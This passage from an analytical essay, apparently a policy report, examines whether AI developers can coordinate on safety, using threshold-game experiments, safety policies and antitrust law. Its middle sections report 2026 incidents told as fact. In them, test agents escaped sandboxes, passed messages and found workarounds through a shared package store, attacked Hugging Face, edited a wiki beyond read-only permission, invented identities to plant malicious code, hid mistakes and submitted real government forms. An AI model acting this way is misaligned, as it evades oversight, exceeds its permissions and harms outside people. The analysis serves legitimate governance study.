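- **The requirement could be anything from 50 to 150.** Each unit now cuts the risk by at most one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to the developer that pays 1 for it. Every developer does better by buying nothing, whatever the others do. Yet if all of them bought 15, each would pay 15 to avoid losing 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
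- **The requirement is between 80 and 120.** A unit can now cut the risk by 2.5 points, which is worth 1.25 to its buyer, so all buying is stable again.

With these numbers, the game changes when the range of uncertainty is 50 units wide. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less. If the loss is equally likely to be 25 or 75, the average is still 50, so a developer that cares only about averages makes the same choice.

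In a laboratory experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that most groups that knew where the dangerous threshold lay contributed enough to avoid it, and uncertainty about the size of the damage made little difference. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, most groups contributed far too little. Promises also became less reliable, as players pledged less than the amount they had proposed for each person and then gave less than they had pledged. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line between small and large uncertainty about the threshold, and behaviour changed sharply around it.

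*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a related experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Groups did worst when they didn't know how likely the different thresholds were, which is arguably the position of AI developers. Groups did better when players showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

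An evaluator could help the ten developers more by narrowing the range for the requirement than by publicizing it. If they all openly agree that the requirement lies between 50 and 150, their uncertainty is common knowledge, but it still makes each of them hold back.

*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to separating the two kinds of doubt. The experimenters put online workers into groups of six and gave each person 30 cents to keep or contribute. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it among all six. Otherwise, the contributions were lost. Some players knew the threshold and knew that everyone else did (common knowledge). Some knew the threshold but couldn't be sure that the others did, so their doubt was about one another. The rest had common knowledge that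 there was a threshold and that nobody knew its size, so their doubt was about the threshold itself.

Deutchman's dissertation, *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (2023), reports the full results of three experiments with 5,580 people in total. Compared with private knowledge of the same threshold, common knowledge raised contributions from 69% to 76%, from 74% to 80% and from 78% to 83%. The effect was small but appeared in all three experiments. When nobody knew the size of the threshold, 73% contributed in one experiment and 77% in another, which was 3 and 6 points below the figures for common knowledge. Only the 6-point gap was statistically significant. In this game, doubt about what others knew and doubt about the threshold reduced contributions by roughly equal and fairly modest amounts.

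A modest effect on how often individuals contribute can have a larger effect on a group's chance of success when every member is needed. The table shows how often six randomly chosen players would succeed, based on contribution rates in the games in which all six had to contribute.

| Experiment | Contributed, private knowledge | Contributed, common knowledge | Groups that succeed, private knowledge | Groups that succeed, common knowledge |
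|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 65% | 78% | 8% | 23% |
| **2** | 76% | 81% | 19% | 28% |
| **3** | 79% | 85% | 24% | 38% |

Common knowledge makes success much more frequent in every row, yet most groups still fail. (With this threshold, the difference in individual contributions was statistically clear only in the first experiment.)

Players with common knowledge expected more of the other players to contribute. They also rated themselves 9 or 10 points more certain of this on a 100-point scale. Deutchman concludes that common knowledge works by reducing doubt about what others will do. This fits the theory, but the experiments only measured certainty and didn't vary it independently. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect.

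An unknown threshold did much less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, and the payoffs don't explain the difference. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, a player who cares only about money should always keep the 30 cents, but about three-quarters of players gave it up. Even with no threshold at all, half or more contributed. It is easier to be generous in a single round with only 30 cents at stake. Players also had to give everything or nothing, so they couldn't quietly give a little less than the others, as a country or a company can. For both reasons, Barrett and Dannenberg's results are probably the better guide to how AI companies would behave.

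### What carries over to AI companies

None of these experiments used AI developers or regulators as subjects. The Danish students on AI courses come closest, and they did somewhat better in the canteen game than the online workers, losing less than $1 a round on average compared with $1.59. But they used about the same cutoff time, and they were playing for imaginary money.

Company executives can also talk to each other, which most of these players couldn't, and that should make coordination easier. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, report that players in earlier stag hunt experiments had difficulty coordinating well without communication but did so regularly when they had to exchange free messages first. In 1997, Clark and colleagues tested a game in which each player gained whenever the other took the risk. Messages helped, but coordination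 remained fairly rare.

Rivalry is the biggest difference between the laboratory and the industry. A player in the loudspeaker or currency game gains nothing when a partner takes the risk alone, but a company often gains when a rival does. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much common knowledge would help companies coordinate. A legal department could help or hinder coordination, because it may work through a rival's likely reasoning more carefully than a student does in two minutes, but may also forbid the conversation with the rival that would make such reasoning unnecessary.

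Companies also differ in size, whereas the players in most of these games were interchangeable. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that the global-game prediction does well in symmetric games but is less accurate when players are unequal. A simple rule, which treats every level of participation by the others as equally likely, predicted individual choices better. A regulator trying to predict what a developer will do may therefore need less detail about everyone's tests than the theory implies.

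The small number of leading developers is more encouraging. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups of 14 to 16 people never did better than the safest outcome when success depended on everyone, while pairs cooperated. In their own sessions, no group settled on a cutoff that needed more than 12 of the 15 players. A joint response that fails if one company stays out would require more coordination than these groups achieved, even when they had perfect public information.

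Repeated dealings may help if the early ones go well. In the currency game, players with a safe payoff of 20 used cutoffs about five points lower if they had already played the version with a safe payoff of 50, where success needed fewer people. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that seeing the group succeed at something easier may have made players trust it more, though they also offer other explanations. Students in a computer room are also very different from competing companies. Still, the result gives developers a reason to practise on joint measures that take little effort and need only a few of them, before an incident calls for a more demanding one that needs them all.

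## Who knew what, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

After an AI incident, outsiders have to rely on notices, logs and press reports to work out who knew what, and many of these come from the companies involved. The best-documented case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because both companies published accounts and outside investigators read many of the agents' records.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but all of them could fetch software packages from a shared store. Agents found ways to leave each other messages there and to reach the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about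 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how OpenAI scored the test.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. A dash means there is no sign that the party knew of the problem.

| Date | OpenAI teams | Hugging Face | Other developers | Evaluators | Regulators and police | Public |
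|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Around 26 May** | One team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | – | – | – | – | – |
| **27 June** | On-call staff trace an alert to the test and its message board, and let the test run | – | – | – | – | – |
| **4–7 July** | After an outage, staff find that agents had taken control of the store; leaders don't know about the message board; tests resume | – | – | – | – | – |
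| **11–13 July** | No team notices the attack | Detects an intruder and cuts off its access | – | – | – | – |
| **16–17 July** | Learn of the attack from Hugging Face's notice | Knows that an AI agent attacked it, but not whose | Can read the notice | Can read the notice | Police have a report from Hugging Face | Can read the notice |
| **19–20 July** | Trace a new alert to the test, then link it to Hugging Face | Learns that the agents were OpenAI's | No change | No change | No change | No change |
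| **21 July** | Publish a first account | Takes part in the announcement | Can read that OpenAI's agents did it | Can read the same | Can read the same | Can read the same |
| **29 July–16 August** | Still investigating | Has published a detailed account | Can read the updates | Three investigators study transcripts at OpenAI | Can read the updates | Can watch a talk in which OpenAI gives a timeline |
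| **26 August** | Publish the technical report | Can read both reports | Can read both reports | METR publishes its findings | Can read both reports | Can read both reports |

### Inside OpenAI

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", which are two different failures.

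In late May the problem was mostly ignorance. One team saw the message board in use, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know it existed.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They worked out that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened.

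These staff misjudged what the signal meant, as if they had put the severity in the running example below zero, rather than waiting for another team to act. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that models had broken out of sandboxes (sealed test environments) before. This may explain the mistake, since people who have patched several harmless escapes will probably expect the next one to be harmless too.

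On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and the outage gave OpenAI another chance to recognise the problem. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of the store, responders rebuilt it, withdrew a shared password and reported a vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. On-call staff had learned about the message board a week earlier, but that information had not reached their leaders, who probably saw the incident as a break-in to one piece of software rather than a group of agents helping each other. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again.

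A conflict of interest may have contributed, since stopping tests slows research. When OpenAI tightened its controls in July, it acknowledged that this came "at the cost of research velocity". However, its account doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the test in June and was overruled.

A lack of common knowledge explains very little at this stage. A company can stop its own test, so one sufficiently worried manager could have stopped this one, whatever the other teams knew. That is roughly what happened on 19 July. An alert came in at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, before they knew that Hugging Face was involved. By then the agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which was much harder to dismiss.

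OpenAI has since deployed a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, and estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The team would then have known what the agents were doing, but the alert of 27 June also reached a person, who let the test continue. OpenAI's plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test are therefore at least as important as the monitoring system.

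### Two halves of the evidence

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. It thought the model might be either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The attack actually came from a leading developer's internal test, a possibility Hugging Face apparently hadn't considered. This differs from Aumann's framework, in which each party starts with a complete list of possible states.

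OpenAI also seems not to have known whose agent was responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, Axios still could not identify whose agent it was in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

By then each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the files were stored. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge, which a group has when its members could work out a fact by pooling what they know, but none could do so alone.

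One exchange made it common knowledge between the two companies. OpenAI blocked the test from running at all that same day and told the public the next day, as one would expect if ignorance was the obstacle. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name on 17 July, a single question in that day's exchange might have settled the matter three days earlier.

Accounts differ on which company contacted the other, and when. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. Willison's timeline is more detailed, but it relies on a talk by OpenAI, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's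 report.

Some of the evidence may have passed through other developers' systems too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse logs of the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers, and there is no sign that their staff looked at what it sent.

### What the disclosure left out

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The attack had been public since 16 July, but the industry as a whole could have common knowledge of its source only after this announcement.

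However, only the bare outline of the attack was common knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Booth adds that the public didn't know how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed unanswered questions. Rivals had little information to help them judge whether their own agents might do the same.

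Developers had common knowledge that something had happened but not of its severity (s in the running example), and opinions differed widely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth it was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. After 21 July, disagreement about what the signal meant explains inaction better than ignorance of the incident does.

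METR's investigation might have narrowed that disagreement sooner if the investigators had received more of the data at the start. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, began work at OpenAI on 29 July. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI later estimated to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They did not get a nearly complete set until their third visit, in mid-August. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" as a result. So even evaluators working on site with a cooperative developer had seriously incomplete information for more than two weeks.

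Their report also can't confirm most of what OpenAI has said about its own staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed to leave out the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The evidence for what OpenAI's teams knew in May, and for what its leaders didn't know in July, is therefore almost entirely the company's own account. That account is more credible because OpenAI admits to embarrassing things in it, such as the decision of 27 June, but a company facing questions about negligence also has reasons to present its leaders as uninformed.

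The investigation had other weaknesses. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR found that it made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting choices. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that built the model decided who investigated and what they saw. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

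### One disclosure after another

After July, other companies began to report their own incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing. A week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

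Irregular, a security startup, ran the tests in these cases. It said Meta's incident involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. If Irregular told each client privately, as the evaluator did in the opening example, each developer could have known about the fault without knowing which rivals had it too.

An evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also had an incident. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and let them use the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. An Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July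 and shut everything down within about an hour.

The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI presumably knew about the Hugging Face incident by then, yet it was still giving agents with fewer safeguards access to the internet. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. An organisation can know about another company's publicly reported incident without seeing what it implies for its own tests.

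The wiki incident shows that a record can be open to everyone without being common knowledge. In May, OpenAI agents doing web research found a way to write on a dormant German-language programming wiki and began editing it, although OpenAI had given them permission only to read. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Anyone could have read the edits, but apparently nobody was looking. The Nightingale Collective, an outside group, later reconstructed the activity but couldn't determine whether the agents were in training or under evaluation.

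On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases from the previous six months and published a framework for reporting such cases. Wheatley reports that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. By the end of the month, the public had also learned that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a phone call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI also found that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. On the same day, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack another.

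Anthropic made further disclosures in October. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. US agencies now call this kind of event a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that break the limits its operator set.

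In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised this. In both cases, detection took much longer than notification. Before it detected the incident, the developer had no warning to share, so a better channel to its rivals would have made no difference during that time.

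### Separate changes and joint ones

This run of disclosures may itself be a coordination game. The first company to admit that its agents have hacked someone gets far more bad publicity than the fifth, so each may be willing to speak once enough others have.

However, the same sequence fits other explanations equally well. A company that reads about a rival's incident learns what to look for in its own logs, and may then find an incident it hadn't known about. Companies may also disclose because somebody else is about to. Google spoke after a journalist's inquiry, and OpenAI spoke when Hugging Face already had the name of its server. Booth notes that no law obliged OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company could hardly have expected to keep it secret for long.

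The available cases are not enough to separate these explanations properly. A useful comparison would include companies that found similar incidents and stayed silent, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, but those companies are missing from the record. The known cases are also few and closely connected. Several involve the same contractor, and AISI's incident involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can't be counted as independent tests of the theory.

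The organisations also made most of the changes to their practices independently. OpenAI stopped all training of the model that had led the attack, rebuilt its test environment and, in September, delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. AISI tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring its tests as they ran. None of these steps depends on what a rival does. They show that companies could act on the warning without common knowledge, but they are little evidence of whether companies could have acted together.

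The training pause that OpenAI announced by late August is a better test. If Anthropic had been holding back only because it doubted that OpenAI would stop, a public announcement should have prompted it to act. Jackson and Ford criticise Anthropic for failing to respond, despite its earlier statements about pausing development. That failure fits a conflict of interests better than a lack of common knowledge. But it is weak evidence, because the pause was brief and Anthropic may have thought OpenAI was fixing a problem of its own.

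Companies were more willing to issue warnings together. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks that called for "collective action", according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories predicted that such attacks would become more frequent and complicated in the following months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They urged organisations to secure critical infrastructure while they still had time. The letter was not an agreement among developers to change how they train or test agents. Developers may also have cooperated privately. Wheatley's article links to a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had secretly joined forces on AI safety.

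### The joint statement on cryptography

Two rival developers and the US government dealt with a shared risk much more deliberately in December 2026. On the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly told the US government and had since been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Each would move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

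The companies' secrecy is a joint response, but their early migration isn't, because either could protect its own systems without the other. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research. If either published, attackers could use the methods and the other's silence would protect nobody. A company that expects its rival to publish might as well publish first and take the credit. Secrecy is therefore stable only if each company is confident enough that the other will stay silent.

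In July, Anthropic had published cryptographic findings on its own. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The difference doesn't prove that the two companies had learned to cooperate, because the July findings affected no systems in use and there was less reason to hide them.

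Several things made coordination easier in December than it would be after a control incident. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so neither company had to admit to causing them. Both companies depend on secure systems, and neither would gain customers from the other's restraint. Researchers can also check a mathematical attack more conclusively than they can judge what an agent's escape implies about a training method. And because both companies reported to the same government, it knew that both had found something and could tell each about the other. It is less clear whether the government did so, or how hard it pressed them to stay quiet.

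The public part went less smoothly. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency revealed that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then publicly backed the government's call to upgrade encryption (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). It was common knowledge that there was a problem, but not how serious it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the two companies coordinated their statements.

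The statement of 5 December was more definite. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. The two companies also pointed out that there are research labs outside America. If another lab finds the same weaknesses and publishes them, the companies' agreement to stay silent will no longer protect anyone who hasn't upgraded.

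## Company policies and competition law: other reasons for not acting together

Incident records show what companies did, but seldom what they would have done if their rivals had acted differently. Some companies' safety policies include clauses that state this in advance. Interpreting those clauses requires knowing exactly when a coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

### How large a private gain changes the game

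The running example became a prisoner's dilemma when a developer that kept training while its rival suspended gained 7 from the rival's customers, but a smaller gain would have been enough. Call the gain g. If B is certain to suspend, A gets s by suspending too and g by continuing to train, so A does better to keep training whenever g is greater than s. If B keeps training, A does better to keep training too, as long as s is below 10. For the incident with s = 4, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever the gain exceeds 4.

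Smaller gains also make joint action harder. If A thinks B will suspend with probability q, suspending is worth 10q − 6 to A and carrying on is worth gq, so A suspends only if q is at least 6/(10 − g).

| Gain from continuing while the rival suspends | Confidence needed when s = 4 | Confidence needed when s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60% | 20% |
| **2** | 75% | 25% |
| **3** | 86% | 29% |
| **4** | 100% | 33% |
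| **7** | No confidence is enough | 67% |

Money affects the payoffs in this game in three ways. If both developers suspend, the revenue they give up lowers s. The 10 is the ground a developer loses by suspending alone. g includes only what a developer gains from its rival's suspension, and it is the only one of the three that can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Public discussion is mostly about the 10. According to Axios, the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That is true in both games, so it doesn't show which one the companies are in.

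The gain may also differ between rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader may be content to keep its position, while a challenger could use a rival's suspension to catch up. Suppose g is 1 for A and 6 for B. B carries on whatever A does, and A can work this out and so carries on too. A could solve the problem by paying B 2.5 to suspend, which would leave each better off suspending than carrying on. But competition law exists to prevent deals like this, in which a company pays a competitor to stop work.

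### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, an exception Mengesha describes as a relaxation of commitments.

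Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, cites "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its commitments because of what it expected its rivals to do.

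Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also had clauses about competitors.

| Policy | Condition | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
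| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Matches or exceeds those rivals' safety, and delays if necessary |
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |
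| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements if this adds little to overall risk, but says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers do or don't adopt similar protections | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is what one would expect in a coordination game, since it acts if the others act. Its promise to be careful while it has a clear lead does not require rivals to be careful too, because a company far ahead loses little by slowing down alone. That commitment lapses once rivals get close enough that the company would lose much more by slowing down.

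OpenAI's clause lets the company relax when a rival is careless. That looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits a coordination game, where the best response to a rival that waits is also to wait. The two games differ when rivals act, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would then take advantage of them, and no company is likely to publish a plan to do that. A safety policy can therefore show that a company wants to be seen as willing to cooperate, but not that it would.

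The clauses are better evidence that developers lack knowledge about one another. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. If four such competitors each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be only about 66%. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to show first that they met the standard.

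Rivals also have to consider how long a promise will last. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Its board can approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, but Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect.

### Promises to slow down if others do

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) stresses how unusual this is for a market leader with a lucrative product. In July, Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest" (Axios). However, his remark fits both games, because in each of them everyone prefers joint restraint to none.

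The Anthropic Institute's condition was that systems exist to stop a bad actor from using a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. A developer in a pure coordination game has no reason to do that, because it does better by suspending when its rivals suspend. Anthropic therefore apparently thinks that at least one developer would gain by cheating. The employees wrote in their petition that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, according to Fortune (2026).

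Verification matters because it can make a conditional promise sensible even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the parties face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B decide every month, g is 7, and each will resume training for good if it catches the other cheating. A loyal developer gets 4 every month. A cheat gets 7 a month until its rival finds out, and nothing after that. How much a developer must care about the future to stay loyal depends on how long detection takes:

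| Time until the rival finds out | Least weight on next month's payoff, compared with this month's, that keeps a developer loyal |
|---|---|
| **1 month** | 43% |
| **3 months** | 75% |
| **12 months** | 93% |

A developer that sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will win the race for good can value a payoff next month at no more than 90% of the same payoff now. It would cooperate if detecting cheating took three months, but cheat if it took a year. Evaluators inside the companies could therefore both reassure rivals and, by detecting cheating quickly, remove the reason to cheat.

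Some recent behaviour is harder to fit into either game. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic did this without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company that delays a release gives up sales but can keep training its models and using them internally, so it may fall behind its rivals much less than if it suspended training.

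Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less sure. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Outsiders can't safely infer a company's payoffs from a single sacrifice.

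### Free riding, lawsuits and secrecy

Even with perfect common knowledge of a danger, several other obstacles would remain. One is free riding, which Mengesha partly blames for weak preparation. If company A suspends training and finds a fix, company B can copy it without having lost any time. Anthropic's promise to copy a rival's better safeguards spreads good practice, but a company that expects to copy safeguards has less reason to develop its own.

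Candour can also expose a company to legal liability. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models mean that it adds fairly little to the total risk. If that model later harmed someone, a plaintiff could use the report to show that the company knew about the risk. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

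Liability can discourage a company from putting warnings in writing, but it also makes ignoring them more expensive. Suppose B would gain 5 by carrying on while A suspends, but would add 3 to the damages it expects to pay. Its net gain would then be 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination game. Liability works best here if B can't deny having received the warning, which is a reason to deliver it in public.

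Trade secrets are another obstacle to acting together. Anthropic may remove technical details of its training methods from the public version of a risk report, along with anything that others could use to cause harm. But a rival may need those technical details to find out whether it is using the same dangerous method. Outside reviewers can see nearly everything, but they can't share confidential information. So a danger can be common knowledge while the information others need to act on it remains private.

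Companies may also prefer to stay vague about when they will act. Mengesha argues that they resist fixed rules because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. In a pure coordination game, A would want B to know exactly when A will suspend, because this would encourage B to join in. If g is greater than s, B could use the same information to plan a sales campaign. Persistent vagueness is therefore evidence of conflicting interests, but only mild evidence, because it can have other causes. The science is uncertain, and Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A lawyer worried about competition law might also advise a company to be vague.

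### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. An agreement to pause AI development looks like a restriction of output.

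Felstead compares four versions of coordinated pausing, and the legal risk rises with the firmness of the companies' commitments to each other:

| Arrangement | What a developer can count on from its rivals | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself** | Nothing beyond their response to public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Each signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause** | A commitment to the auditor | Uncertain; the rule of reason might apply |
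| **The developers sign a pausing agreement** | A commitment to one another | High; possibly illegal *per se* |
| **A law requires the pause** | A legal duty | None for obeying the law |

Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold. But Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. Competition law can therefore discourage the arrangements that would give companies confidence in one another.

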